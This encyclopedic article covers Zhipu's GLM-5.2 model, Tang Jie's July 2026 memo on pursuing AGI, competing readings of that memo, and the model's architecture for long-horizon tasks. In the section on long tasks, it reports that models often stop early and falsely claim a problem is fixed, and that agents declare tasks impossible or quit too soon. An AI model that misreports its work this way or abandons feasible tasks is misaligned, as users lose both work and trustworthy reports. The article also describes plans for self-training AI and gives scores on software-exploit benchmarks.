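# Zhipu's stated strategy for artificial general intelligence around GLM-5.2

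## Zhipu, GLM-5.2 and the statements of June and July 2026

Zhipu is a Chinese artificial intelligence company based in Beijing. It develops and sells access to the GLM series of large language models, which write text and computer code. Outside China it uses the name Z.ai, and its shares trade in Hong Kong as Knowledge Atlas Technology. In June 2026 Zhipu released GLM-5.2, its most capable open model at the time. In July its founder, Tang Jie, told staff that the company would spend the next two years on research towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) and put this ahead of quick income from applications. AGI is AI that matches or surpasses people across intellectual work. These announcements reached the public by different routes, and some are much easier to check than others.

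### Origins and people

Researchers from Tsinghua University in Beijing founded Zhipu in 2019. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Achieves Major Breakthrough* (2026) traces the company to the work of the Knowledge Engineering Group, a laboratory in Tsinghua's computer science department. Tang is a professor in that department and a member of the laboratory. Zhang Peng is Zhipu's chief executive, though a June 2026 headline on the finance site Wallstreetcn gave Tang that title. Jiang (2026), in the South China Morning Post article *China's Zhipu AI defies market slump with pursuit of AGI*, calls Tang a co-founder, while Tang signs himself as founder.

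The laboratory's work began well before the company was founded. In the July memo, his letter to staff of 11 July 2026, Tang starts the story in 2006 with an academic search engine that ran on a single desktop computer and took ten years to reach some ten million users. The Chinese business news site 36Kr printed the letter in full as *智谱创始人唐杰发内部信* (2026). Tang then says that GLM-130B, a language model with 130 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), came a year and a half before ChatGPT became popular. This overstates the lead, because his own lecture slides, *GLM*, date GLM-130B to August 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November that year. The finished model was about three months ahead. A year and a half could at most be the lead counted from the start of the project.

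Zhipu listed on the Hong Kong Stock Exchange on 8 January 2026. The Beijing Municipal Government's *'Global LLM First–Mover' Goes to Beijing* (2026) calls it the first company in the world to go public with general-purpose foundation models as its core business. The issue price was HK$116.2 a share, according to Lianxian Insight's *市值一路走高，智谱为何还焦虑？* (2026), and the shares reached HK$2,980 on 22 June, shortly after the release of GLM-5.2. Revenue for 2025 was 724 million yuan. By 13 July, Jiang reported, the price had fallen to HK$1,645, still about fourteen times the issue price. Because the valuation is so far ahead of sales, shareholders as well as staff pay attention to what Tang writes about future income.

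### What Zhipu makes and how others can use it

GLM-5.2 is a foundation model, a large neural network that is trained on very broad data and can serve many purposes, from answering questions to writing software. It processes text as tokens, which are word fragments. Its context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once, is one million tokens, roughly the length of several long novels. A model works as an agent when it uses tools, such as a web browser or a code editor, and acts over many steps towards a goal.

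The maker of a closed model keeps the trained parameters, also called weights, private, so customers can use the model only through the maker's own service. Developers usually reach it through an API, a paid interface that lets their software send requests and receive answers. The maker of an open-weights model publishes the weights for download, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the model, examine it or train it further. The maker may still keep the training data and the full training system private. Zhipu and most newspapers call GLM-5.2 "open source", but the phrase covers the weights and may cover little else. Zhipu chose the MIT licence for the weights, a short licence that allows use, change and sale with almost no conditions.

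Zhipu has used both approaches. Tang's 2024 slides, *The ChatGLM's Road to AGI*, list GLM-130B and the much smaller ChatGLM-6B as open, and ChatGLM-130B and GLM-4 as available only through the API. In compressed form, ChatGLM-6B needed 6 gigabytes of memory, so it could run on an ordinary personal computer. Zhipu publishes GLM-5.2's weights and also charges for running the model, through its API and through the GLM Coding Plan, a subscription for using GLM models inside programming tools.

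### June and July 2026 in order

Zhipu opened GLM-5.2 to its subscribers on 13 June, but they could not download the model until the weights were released on 16–17 June. The Spanish news site Qué! described the MIT licence in *GLM-5.2* (2026) before 7 a.m. Madrid time on 17 June. The release is the easiest event of these weeks to verify, since anyone can download the files and read the licence. By 26 June the South China Morning Post was comparing the model's reception to that of DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap and capable model had shaken the industry in early 2025. Its article, *China's Zhipu AI sparks new 'DeepSeek moment' with cost-effective coding model* (Shen, 2026), reported that GLM-5.2 was the first Chinese model to rank in the global top three on a major benchmark.

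Tang also makes claims in public posts. Around 19 June someone asked online when Chinese models would reach the level of Fable, Anthropic's closed model. Elon Musk suggested the first quarter of 2027, and Tang replied that it would not take that long. The exchange is recorded in the Wallstreetcn headline that mislabelled him as chief executive, which is listed beneath *智谱创始人唐杰发布内部信* (2026), 36Kr's copy of the July memo. Tang's reply is first-hand and public, but it is only one line long and gives no reasoning.

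In May Tang wrote on the social network X that Zhipu would release a natively multimodal model within months, according to NetEase's *智谱创始人唐杰透露*. Such a model learns from images or sound together with text from the start. On 27 August, as he had predicted, Zhipu announced GLM-5.3-Flash. *Zhipu AI presenta el GLM-5.3-Flash con 100 000 chips chinos* (2026), published by the Chinese state portal China.org.cn, describes it as the first natively multimodal model in the GLM-5 series. The article also compares its price with that of GLM-5.3, so GLM-5.2 had at least two successors before the end of the summer. Tang's description of GLM-5.2 as Zhipu's strongest open model therefore applies only to July 2026.

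On 2 July the Spanish news agency EFE published *China acelera con modelos abiertos y bajos precios en su carrera* (2026), a dispatch from Beijing. The version on EFE's own site, by Álvaro Alfaro, is set partly in Zhipu's offices in the Zhongguancun technology district. Alfaro describes Zhipu and its Chinese competitors as combining openness, low prices and fast commercial roll-out. The dispatch may have resulted partly from an official invitation, because a photo caption in Jiang's article mentions a government-organised media tour of Zhipu's headquarters on 25 June.

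This coverage also included the claim that open models are rapidly catching up with closed ones. An unsigned Spanish summary that appears to follow the EFE dispatch, *China acelera la IA con modelos abiertos y precios bajos*, attributes it to researchers in the sector without naming them. This is weak sourcing for such an important claim, because it does not show whether the researchers work for Zhipu, a competitor or neither, or which measurements they had in mind.

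On 8 July the first lock-up on Zhipu's shares expired, which allowed some early holders to sell. 36Kr wrote that the price held steady afterwards, but the headline of Song's (2026) report for China News Service, *解禁后股价巨震，智谱创始人唐杰发内部信*, described violent swings. Zhipu announced a sale of new shares on 9 July and completed it on 13 July, raising HK$31.4 billion, according to taibo.cn's *Zhipu completes HKD 31.4 billion placement for Tang Jie* (2026). The sale announcement is the most formal of the June and July statements, because a company listed in Hong Kong has to announce such a sale through the exchange, with the number of shares and the price.

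Zhipu's competitor MiniMax, which had also listed in January, was under pressure from investors too. On 10 July its founder, Yan Junjie, told staff in a letter that he would take no salary until the company achieved AGI. Tang's letter followed a day later, and National Business Daily's *两家大模型公司“前后脚”发布内部信* (2026) discussed the two together. Both founders wrote about AGI, patience and open source while shareholders were gaining the right to sell, but Yan focused on personal commitment and Tang on research.

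### How the July memo became public

In the letter, titled 巨浪已来 ("The giant wave has arrived"), Tang announces the Touch High plan, Zhipu's two-year programme to put foundation-model research ahead of short-term income from applications. He also argues for sharing the results openly.

Zhipu does not appear to have published the letter. The full Chinese text comes from 36Kr, whose AI channel, Intelligence Emergence (智能涌现), presented it as an exclusive. Wallstreetcn carried 36Kr's text at 19:32 on 11 July. At 20:11 the technology site TMTPost ran a short item, *智谱唐杰内部信称将开启Touch High（摸高）计划*, crediting LatePost, so at least two newsrooms had the contents that evening. Popa (2026), in *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI*, cited a Bloomberg report of 12 July based on the letter, and Jiang wrote a day later that the South China Morning Post had seen it.

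The passages that these outlets quote or paraphrase agree with 36Kr's text, and there is little reason to doubt that the letter is genuine. It is less certain that the public text is complete. The copies on Wallstreetcn and the portal Ifeng both come from 36Kr, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. English-language readers had to rely mostly on excerpts and summaries.

Calling the letter "internal" is also imprecise. Tang addressed it to everyone at Zhipu and to "partners who care about the future of artificial intelligence", which suggests he expected people outside the company to read it. He issued it two days after Zhipu announced the share sale and two days before the sale closed. None of the reports explains how 36Kr or LatePost obtained the letter, and a deliberate release is only one possibility. Still, it makes sense to treat the letter as a statement to the public as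 well as to staff, and to expect some persuasion in it.

At least one passage seems to be older than the rest of the letter. Tang wrote that Zhipu had recently released GLM-5.2 to all users and "will" open it under the MIT licence, although the weights had by then been public for more than three weeks. 36Kr's introduction, on the same page, places the open release in June. The future tense would have been correct between 13 June and the publication of the weights, so the sentence probably came from launch material written in those days. The error is harmless in itself, but it shows that the letter is unreliable on dates, as with GLM-130B, and that dates should be taken from other sources where possible.

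### The sentence about short-term income

The memo's best-known line in English is probably that Zhipu "would not pursue short-term monetisation from AI applications". That wording seems to have first appeared in Jiang's report of 13 July, which puts it in quotation marks. It translates Tang's Chinese, 不追求短期的应用变现 (literally "not pursuing short-term monetisation of applications"), which 36Kr had made public two days earlier. The Chinese phrase is part of a longer sentence about strategic investment over the next two years, and Tang goes on to name the next high ground of AGI as the target. Jiang added the word "AI" and changed Tang's first-person plan to reported speech, but kept the meaning.

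Other summaries changed more, among them the TMTPost item and two English reports: TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026) and an article in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard.

| Version | What Zhipu sets aside |
|---|---|
| 36Kr, Chinese text of the memo | 短期的应用变现 (short-term monetisation of applications) |
| Jiang, South China Morning Post | "short-term monetisation from AI applications" |
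| TMTPost, crediting LatePost | 短期商业变现 (short-term commercial monetisation) |
| TechNode, crediting LatePost | "short-term commercialization" |
| The Standard | "short-term commercialization" |

The last three versions leave out the word 应用, "applications". In the software industry, an application is usually a finished product built on a model, such as a chatbot for consumers or a tool for banks. Selling access to the model itself, through an API or a subscription, is a different business. If Tang meant "applications" in this sense, Zhipu could keep earning money from GLM-5.2 in the short term, whereas "commercialization" would appear to rule that out. Tang did not define the term and may have used it loosely, but the Chinese text does not support the idea that Zhipu promised to stop selling its models.

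The reports also differ on how new the plan was. The Standard described a pivot towards AGI, while TMTPost wrote that Zhipu would continue on its existing course. TMTPost's account is closer to the letter, in which Tang describes the day of the stock market listing, six months earlier, as the moment when Zhipu returned fully to foundation-model research. He presents the Touch High plan as a further choice of the same kind.

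## What Zhipu means by AGI

Tang and the chief executive, Zhang Peng, both say that Zhipu is working towards AGI, but Tang sets a much higher standard for it. In an interview published in June 2026, Zhang described something close to the ordinary meaning, an AI about as capable as an average person across many tasks. In the July memo, Tang said that AGI requires the combined wisdom of humanity. The company's older motto, about making machines think like humans, doesn't exactly fit either definition.

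### Making machines think like humans

On 10 January 2026, two days after Zhipu's stock market listing, Tang used the motto as the title of a talk at AGI-Next, a Beijing conference that Zhipu hosted with Tsinghua University. According to the abridged translation in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), Tang traced the idea to 2019, when he and his colleagues began to ask whether machines could think "even just a little bit, like humans", and founded Zhipu. In the July memo, he applies the motto to 2021 and 2022. He writes that most people then thought the goal was as wild as a moon landing, and that Zhipu built GLM-130B anyway.

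Both dates come from Tang's recollections in 2026. His lecture slides *大模型时代的认知智能* ("Cognitive intelligence in the era of large models") offer some older support for the general idea, because they reuse several slides that he marked as dating from 2019. "Cognitive intelligence" is his term for understanding and reasoning, as opposed to recognising images or speech.

The motto could mean that a machine should think as people do, or only that its results should be as good as theirs. In January Tang leaned towards the first meaning. He compared the history of large models to a child's education, saying that models first memorised the world's knowledge and then learned to reason. He then listed abilities that people have and models lack: combining sight, sound and touch into one perception, having several kinds of memory, continuing to learn, reflecting on what they do, and being aware of themselves.

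This is an analogy for choosing research topics, and Tang did not claim that a language model works like a brain. In the same talk, he also described computers as machines for representing data, running programs and searching. He suggested that combining these abilities might produce superintelligence, since computers can outdo people at each of them.

Zhang is more interested in results. Geopolitechs' *An exclusive interview with Zhipu CEO* translates his conversation with Fang Sanwen, founder of the Chinese investment site Xueqiu. Zhang pointed out that Alan Turing had defined intelligence by behaviour, and said that people often approach AGI the same way. He added that researchers gave up trying to explain every internal step, reasoning that the human brain is a black box too, and began to judge systems by their inputs and outputs.

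### The argument of the July memo

The memo mentions the motto only as history, and its main argument begins with business. In 36Kr's text, Tang writes that real commercial opportunities come from jumps in the "upper bound of intelligence" (智能上界), the most that any machine can do, and never from small adjustments to products. He claims that whoever raises that bound even slightly can redefine what every industry is capable of. He then says that AI is moving from perception to cognition, as machines that could see and hear start to understand and reason, and that AGI comes next. He offers no evidence that AGI follows directly from this stage.

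He then defines AGI as "the sum of the wisdom of all humanity", as opposed to the wisdom of one genius, and says it should be able to create original knowledge on the level of the theory of relativity. He calls this the only standard for judging whether anyone has truly reached the summit. It is much more demanding than the ordinary meaning of AGI.

Tang describes three obstacles as mountains, and Zhipu will spend its money on four "engines". The first three engines have nearly the same names as the mountains.

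| Mountain | Engine | What Tang wants from it |
|---|---|---|
| Long-horizon tasks | Long-horizon tasks | A model that can split a goal such as designing a cancer drug molecule into thousands of subtasks |
| Fully autonomous agent systems | Autonomous agent systems | Thousands of specialised agents that debate, check code and share out resources |
| Self-evolution | Full self-training | AI systems that produce their own training data and rewrite their own code |
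| (none) | Safety governance | Ethics and law built into the model, and research into how it reaches decisions |

*中国最像Anthropic的公司，要移走“三座大山”* (2026), by the technology commentary outlet 字母榜, explains the three obstacles more plainly than Tang does. The first is whether a single AI can finish a complicated job alone. The second is whether a group of AIs can work together like a company, where someone has to set goals, grant permissions and check results. The third is whether AI can take over the work of training AI, from writing code to designing the next experiment. 字母榜 doesn't count safety as a separate obstacle, but says it is listed alongside the three because they are dangerous: a system that acts for weeks, works in large groups and changes itself can also spread its mistakes. Tang writes that safety is the engine he most wants to stress.

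Under the second mountain, he names three abilities that researchers once thought would need a new paradigm: memory, continual learning and self-judgement. He believes these problems are gradually disappearing. Long context windows, together with software that looks up documents while the model answers, come close to a basic form of memory. Leading models show the beginnings of self-judgement. He also argues that frequent new releases are close to continual learning. This last argument is the weakest, because although a company learns something by replacing its model every few months, the model in use between releases learns nothing from its work.

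Once AI is past the mountains, Tang expects it to learn what "I" means, then to reach human emotion and finally consciousness, on the way to superintelligence. In support, he cites a report from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind as claiming that growing computing power could "squeeze out" superintelligence even if no single model ever exceeded human ability. If the number of AGI copies the world can run grew tenfold each year, there would be a hundred million after five years.

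Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, do treat large collectives of AI agents as one of four possible routes to superintelligence. They also estimate that effective computing power, which combines better chips, more spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. But they discuss frictions along every route, think the current approach may reach its limits by the end of the decade, and conclude only that continued acceleration "cannot be ruled out", whereas Tang calls the trend irreversible.

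Genewein and colleagues also define the terms differently from Tang, using "AGI" for a system at human level and "superintelligence" for one more capable than large organisations of people. They would count a machine with the summed wisdom of humanity as superintelligence, while Tang calls it AGI and places superintelligence after it. The hundred million copies in his example are copies of a human-level system, which does not meet his own definition of AGI. The argument supports the idea that many human-level systems could together form a more capable one, but it does not show how Zhipu would reach the summit that Tang describes.

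He ends the letter with a line that many headlines used, 不登顶，就是失败, which The Standard translates as "anything short of the summit is failure."

### Relativity and the Einstein test

Tang's mention of relativity recalls a test that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed for AGI. In February 2026 he suggested training an AI only on knowledge available up to 1911 and seeing whether it could discover general relativity by itself, as Einstein did in 1915. "If that is possible, that would be AGI," he said, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*. In an earlier interview, which *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed* quotes, he asked whether a system could come up with relativity using the information Einstein had, and said he had always used the invention of new hypotheses as a benchmark for AGI.

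The test is not in the July memo, where Tang mentions neither Einstein nor Hassabis and proposes no cutoff date for an AI's knowledge. 字母榜 introduced the test, attributing it to the DeepMind report that Tang cites. It added a remark by Hassabis that today's systems cannot pass the test and that something is missing, then identified the missing part as what Tang calls the three mountains. This is a reasonable way to explain the memo, but the link is 字母榜's own. Readers who see the test in coverage of Zhipu could easily think the company had adopted it as its standard.

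That would be a stronger commitment than the one Tang made, because researchers can run a version of Hassabis's test. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) describes removing general relativity from the training data, giving the system observations from before Einstein's theory along with consistency requirements, and seeing whether it invents similar principles. The examiners already know the answer, so they can tell whether the system found it. A recent project called Machina Mirabilis has attempted this test.

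Tang's standard has no such answer. He asks for original knowledge "on the level of" relativity, and somebody would have to decide what belongs on that level. AI systems already produce original results. Genewein and colleagues list examples including a proof in fluid dynamics, for a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, and a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about quantum computers. Hassabis would probably not count these, since he distinguishes inventing a conjecture from proving one that somebody else proposed. Tang does not make this distinction, so people could disagree about whether AI has nearly met his standard or hardly begun to.

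Failure to meet Tang's criterion would also be hard to interpret, because the criterion cannot separate the limits of AI from the limits of physics. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* considers the objection that physics may have no simple, testable revolutions left, in which case even an excellent AI would find none. The paper says it is too early to conclude this, but it proposes historical and artificial test worlds partly to tell the two kinds of limits apart.

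### What was new in July

Zhang told Fang that Zhipu had pursued AGI from its first day, and Tang had given a lecture on "ChatGLM's Road to AGI" in 2024. Most of the July research list had also come up before. In January Tang had said that once AI could complete people's long tasks it would have achieved "an occupation", meaning it could do a whole job. He had also talked that month about machines that criticise themselves, learn by themselves and may one day be conscious. In May he wrote on X that long-horizon tasks were the most likely breakthrough of the year. His example, in NetEase's copy of the post, was a model that hunts for software flaws day and night with a professional hacker's intuition, and he used it again in the memo.

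The definition of AGI changed most. In January, Tang spoke of five layers of thinking and hoped that better memory and continual learning might make machines "just a little bit stronger than humans". Zhang said in an interview that AGI has no authoritative definition and is probably achievable "as long as we define the goal properly". He gave the average human level across various capabilities as one common view. He said Zhipu had its own definition, and later in the interview described a path with five levels: learning and compressing knowledge, reasoning, self-learning, rudimentary consciousness and full consciousness. He estimated that today's models are somewhere in the middle of self-learning.

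Neither man had spoken of humanity's combined wisdom in these terms, though Tang came close in January when he discussed memory. He added a fourth level, humanity's written record, to an individual's short-term, working and long-term memory, and said that what a person knows hardly counts as knowledge until someone records it. The phrase "the sum of the wisdom of all humanity" could have grown out of that idea, but it describes something far beyond a machine slightly stronger than a person.

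Tang had also become more confident about the obstacles. In January he called models' memory and continual learning insufficient. Six months later he said both problems were dissolving. Zhipu released GLM-5.2, with its long context window, between the two statements, which may explain part of the change, but the memo contains no measurement of either ability.

In January, Tang called multimodal "sensory integration", the combining of sight, sound and other senses, a key priority for 2026 and a condition for long tasks in real workplaces. It is not among the four engines listed in July. Zhipu still released a natively multimodal model in late August, so the July list cannot cover all of the company's research.

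The presentation was also new. The programme had a name and a two-year period, and it treated safety as an engine in its own right alongside the other directions. The attitude to the frontier had changed too. Zhang had contrasted American companies, which concentrate capital on reaching the highest point, with a Chinese approach that keeps "laying eggs along the way" by turning each advance into something useful. He said a company could no longer perfect its algorithms first and think about delivery later. Tang's plan to push upwards while competitors hurry to earn money sounds much more like Zhang's description of the Americans. The two positions can be reconciled if Zhipu keeps selling what it builds along the way, but the emphasis had clearly shifted.

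### How anyone could tell whether Zhipu had succeeded

Tang defines AGI and calls his definition the only standard, but it is close to unusable as a test, for reasons that the comparison with Hassabis shows. He gives no date for reaching AGI. The two years in the memo are a period of investment aimed at "the next high ground of AGI", and he does not say what that high ground is or promise to reach the summit by 2028. "Anything short of the summit is failure" sounds like a severe commitment, but without a deadline there is no point at which Zhipu would have failed to meet it.

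Zhang's levels come closest to a set of milestones, but he did not say what a model must do to pass from one to the next. The top two levels depend on consciousness, for which scientists have no agreed test, and he said that "we cannot guarantee 100 percent success" while people do not understand how intelligence forms. He called the time needed "the real question" but gave no estimate. Tang's only dated forecast of the summer, his reply to Musk about Fable, was about a competitor's product rather than AGI.

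Zhipu's research directions are easier to check than its final goal. By the middle of 2028, outsiders should be able to see whether Zhipu has a model that can sustain a project for several weeks, or one that does most of the work of training its successor. Tang gives no thresholds, such as a success rate or a maximum amount of human help, so the results will be open to dispute. Still, other people can measure these abilities, which makes them a fairer basis for judging the plan than the theory of relativity.

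### Investor message or research plan

Several Chinese commentators thought the letter was really about the share price. The sharpest was the commentary account 版面之外, whose article *智谱，害怕成为下一个MiniMax* (2026) ("Zhipu is afraid of becoming the next MiniMax") ran on the business site Huxiu the day after the letter. The article argued that after the lock-up on MiniMax's shares ended, investors began to value that company like an ordinary software business, by revenue, growth and the cost of winning customers, and the shares collapsed. It argued that Tang wanted to claim the label "AGI company" before the market could call Zhipu a "coding company" and value it the same way. As evidence, it noted that Tang gave no revenue figure and hardly mentioned coding, the business that had pushed Zhipu's market value so high.

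The published text does have these omissions. Code appears only as something that agents will review and models will write or rebuild, and the discussion of Zhipu's success in coding comes from 36Kr's introduction. The motive is an inference, but the timing fits, and DoNews made the same connection in its headline, *股价暴跌后，智谱老板唐杰发内部信* (2026), which places the letter "after the share price plunge". 字母榜 instead linked the letter to the sale of new shares. Zhipu had announced that it would spend the proceeds by the end of 2027, and in this reading Tang was explaining where the money would go.

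AI商业评论's *巨浪已来，还是压力已至？* (2026) ("Has the giant wave arrived, or the pressure?"), a commentary carried by TMTPost, argues that the letter's content is about technology, but its timing makes it a very typical message to the capital market, meant to shift attention from this year's profit to the chance of owning the platform of the AGI era. The article also takes seriously Zhipu's decision to keep putting resources into the hardest and least certain work, and warns that investors will not pay for a dream forever.

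The main reason to take Tang at his word is what he and Zhipu did before July. He had set out most of the research directions months before the lock-up ended, so he did not invent them to calm shareholders. Zhipu was also spending heavily on research, with National Business Daily putting the 2025 figure at 3.18 billion yuan, more than four times the company's revenue. That supports the claim that research comes first, but the same report gives a net loss of 4.72 billion yuan for the year. A company losing that much needs investors who believe in its distant goal, which gives Tang a reason to describe the goal as grandly as possible even if he means every word. The research directions therefore deserve more trust than his description of the goal.

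## Long tasks and how GLM-5.2 was built for them

Long-horizon tasks come first in the July memo's list of research directions. These are jobs that take a model hours and many dependent steps, such as building a compiler. Zhipu already had GLM-5.2, which its model card, *GLM-5.2-FP8*, introduces as the company's flagship for this kind of work. In May, before the model's release, Tang had given his reasons for focusing on such tasks.

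### Tang's argument for long tasks

In the X post where he called long-horizon tasks the year's most likely breakthrough, Tang described large language models (LLMs) that learn to complete long, complex jobs by acting in a software environment. He thought this was "perhaps where the true value of LLMs lies". To explain the appeal, 字母榜 compares today's model to a well-read consultant who answers one question at a time, and the model Tang wants to an employee who takes a goal and works on it for hours or weeks until there is something to deliver.

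字母榜 also lists the steps in Tang's example, a model that hunts for software flaws. A security researcher reads the code, sets up a test environment, tries different lines of attack, discards false alarms and checks that the remaining finds are real. A model might manage each step separately and still deliver nothing useful, because a flaw that hasn't been verified may not be real. In NetEase's copy of the post, Tang says that once a model has learned a professional's method, its owner can run it day and night and collect rewards from bounty sites such as HackerOne.

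GLM-5.2's own record in cybersecurity is uneven. SemiAnalysis's InferenceX page on GLM-5.2 lists scores that Zhipu published in August. The model scored 77.2 on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find and confirm flaws in source code, but only 24.4 on ExploitBench, which requires working attacks. On ExploitGym, which counts completed attacks, it finished 29 tasks with a two-hour budget and 39 with a six-hour one, so tripling the time raised the total by about a third.

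Tang ended the technical part of his post with a ranking. He called a million-token context window the "necessary baseline", memory and continual learning prerequisites, working with an environment the breakthrough point, and a model's ability to judge its own work the "tipping point". GLM-5.2 provided the million-token window a few weeks later. Tang also defined AGI as humanity's collective intelligence and mentioned "the bar set by Hassabis". The definition in the July memo therefore goes back at least to May, and Tang connected it with Hassabis before 字母榜 did.

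### Why length is hard

If a model gets each step of a job right with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, it gets all *n* steps right with probability *p*ⁿ. At 99% reliability per step, a 10-step job succeeds about 90% of the time, a 100-step job about 37% of the time, and a 1,000-step job almost never. A model that looks excellent in short exchanges can therefore be useless for long jobs.

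Error correction makes a model more likely to finish a long task, because a mistake that it notices and repairs takes some time but doesn't ruin the whole task. If the model repairs nine out of ten mistakes, the rate of lasting errors falls from one step in 100 to one in 1,000. The table assumes the same 99% reliability for each step and varies only the share of mistakes repaired.

| Share of mistakes repaired | All 100 steps end up right | All 1,000 steps end up right |
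|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.004% |
| Half | 61% | 0.7% |
| Nine in ten | 90% | 37% |
| Ninety-nine in a hundred | 99% | 90% |

In real work, mistakes are not independent. One bad design decision early on can spoil everything that follows, while many other mistakes, such as a failed search, do no harm. Still, the calculation gives a rough idea of the demands. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a set of very long programming tasks, reports a median of 2,347 steps. To have an even chance of completing that many steps, a model could leave only about one error uncorrected in every 3,400.

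Zhipu's Zixuan Li, who introduced himself as head of Z.ai, described the problem in a similar way in a talk shortly before GLM-5.2 came out (transcribed in Conffab's *Towards Long-Horizon Tasks*). He discussed a Zhipu experiment in which a model tried to speed up a vector database, a program that searches for similar items. Early attempts reached 6,500 queries per second. After 600 runs, many of them failures, the model reached 21,500. For Li, long-horizon ability means that a model can fail a hundred times, learn from the failures and find a new strategy.

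Zhipu's project page, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, says that earlier models applied familiar techniques and then stopped improving, even with more time, whereas GLM-5.1, the predecessor of GLM-5.2, kept revising its strategy over hundreds of rounds. *GLM 5.1 Aims for Long-Running Tasks*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says GLM-5.1 can work on a single task for up to about eight hours.

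All of this depends on the model knowing when it has gone wrong. Li said that models often stop early and report that they have fixed a problem when they have not. Desai and colleagues found the same weakness in 1,300 logged attempts by 13 combinations of model and software. Agents checked their own work badly, declared tasks impossible or stopped too soon. These findings support Tang's view that self-judgement is the tipping point, and suggest that a larger context window would not be enough by itself.

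### A large network that uses a small part of itself

Long tasks use many tokens, so the amount of computation per token matters. GLM-5.2 is a transformer, the standard design for language models, and passes every token through 78 layers. Each layer has an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes the result. Zhipu reduced the computation needed for both.

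For the feed-forward blocks it used a mixture of experts, a design that divides a block into many small networks and runs only a few of them at a time. According to Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, the first three layers have ordinary blocks, and each of the other 75 has 256 experts plus one shared expert that always runs. The model selects eight of the 256 for every token, so about 40 billion parameters, roughly 5% of the total, are active for any token. This reduces computation but not memory use, because a computer still has to hold all the experts. The day after the release, Willison (2026) reported in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* that the full model takes up 1.51 terabytes.

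Zhipu's project page gives the total as 744 billion parameters, while its model card gives 753 billion. SemiAnalysis reports that the published files contain 753.3 billion. The lower figure probably leaves out an extra layer that Zhipu added to speed up text generation. The 257 experts in one such layer would hold about 9.7 billion parameters, close to the 9 billion gap, based on the published dimensions and assuming the usual three weight matrices per expert.

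### Choosing which earlier tokens to use

In ordinary attention, the model compares each new token with every token before it. A text ten times longer needs about a hundred times as many comparisons, so a million-token window takes a very large amount of computation.

GLM-5.2 uses DeepSeek Sparse Attention, a method that DeepSeek developed. A small component called an indexer first gives every earlier token a score, and the main attention step then works only with the 2,048 highest-scoring ones. At the end of a full window, that is one token in 512. *LongStraw* (2026), a paper on training models with very long texts, gives the formula for the score of an earlier token *s* when the model processes token *t*:

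*I*(*t*, *s*) = Σⱼ *w*(*t*, *j*) · max(0, *q*(*t*, *j*) · *k*(*s*))

Here *k*(*s*) is a list of 128 numbers that represents the earlier token, and *q*(*t*, *j*) is one of 32 such lists that represent the current token. Multiplying two lists number by number and adding the results measures how well they match. The formula sets negative matches to zero, weights the 32 results by *w* and adds them.

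Zhipu had used smaller models to test kinds of attention that need less computation. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on the model family, describes one in which alternate layers could use only nearby tokens. This simple version lost about 30 points on RULER, a test of long-context ability, with texts of 128,000 tokens. Choosing more carefully which layers kept full attention recovered much of the loss. An indexer avoids this problem because it can select tokens from anywhere in the text.

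But the indexer still has to score every earlier token. Each comparison takes little compute, but the total adds up with a million tokens and 78 layers. Raschka cites a study of an earlier method, IndexCache, which found that indexers in neighbouring layers chose 70% to 100% of the same tokens, so much of their work was repeated.

Zhipu's response was IndexShare, the main architectural change in GLM-5.2. One layer runs the indexer, and the next three reuse the list of tokens it selects but calculate their own attention weights. Some layers near the start of the stack depart from this pattern, and *LongStraw* counts 21 layers in total that run an indexer and 57 that reuse a list. Zhipu trained the model with this arrangement, which let the indexers adapt to the layers that depended on them.

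Zhipu says that IndexShare cuts the arithmetic needed per token by a factor of 2.9 at a context of one million tokens. Raschka warns that this is an estimate of computation and doesn't mean that the model runs 2.9 times faster. The stored information about earlier tokens still takes up memory, and moving it takes time. In the IndexCache study, a model other than GLM-5.2 processed the prompt up to 1.82 times faster and generated the answer up to 1.48 times faster when it kept only a quarter of its indexers, with 200,000 tokens of context. Those figures may be a better guide to the speedup a user would notice.

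The extra layer also improves speed through speculative decoding, in which it drafts several tokens ahead and the main model accepts or rejects them. Zhipu reports that GLM-5.2 accepts 5.47 drafted tokens on average, up from 4.56 before its changes.

### A million tokens, accepted and used

GLM-5.2's context window holds 1,048,576 tokens, about five times as many as GLM-5.1's. An agent can therefore keep more of the code, error messages and earlier decisions in its context. When the window is full, the software around the model, called a harness, has to shorten or discard some of the history, which may remove an important detail.

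Li put less weight on large context windows than Tang did. He listed the idea that they make long tasks easy as a misconception, pointing out that GLM-5.1 had a window of only 200,000 tokens and did better than some models with a million. He said a good harness could record the goal and repeat it to the model. But he also promised a larger window in the next model, so he evidently thought it useful, though not decisive.

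A model can accept a million tokens and still overlook what is in them. Zhipu acknowledged this in its launch post, writing that a million-token context is "easy to claim, but much harder to keep reliable", as quoted in The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 closes in on closed-source leaders in coding marathons*. The model card calls GLM-5.2's context "solid" but lists no test of recall or reasoning at different lengths up to a million tokens. Zhipu ran several of its coding tests with much smaller windows, 256,000 tokens for Terminal-Bench and 400,000 for SWE-bench Pro.

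The outside evidence on how well GLM-5.2 uses its long window is indirect. Three organisations ran it on long programming jobs with the full window available, and it did much better than GLM-5.1. Those scores show that it can work for hours, but not how full the window became or whether the model could still use a detail from the beginning. Attempts at SWE-Marathon consumed 27.2 million tokens on average, but that total counts the same text again whenever the agent sends it back to the model, so it does not show how full the window became either. A direct test would place information throughout a very long text and check whether GLM-5.2 could combine it correctly. Zhipu's card cites no independent test of this kind.

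### How hard the model thinks

GLM-5.2 can write out intermediate reasoning before it answers. Users can set the reasoning effort to High or Max (the default), or switch reasoning off. More reasoning can help a model plan and catch errors, but it adds time and expense to every step of a long job.

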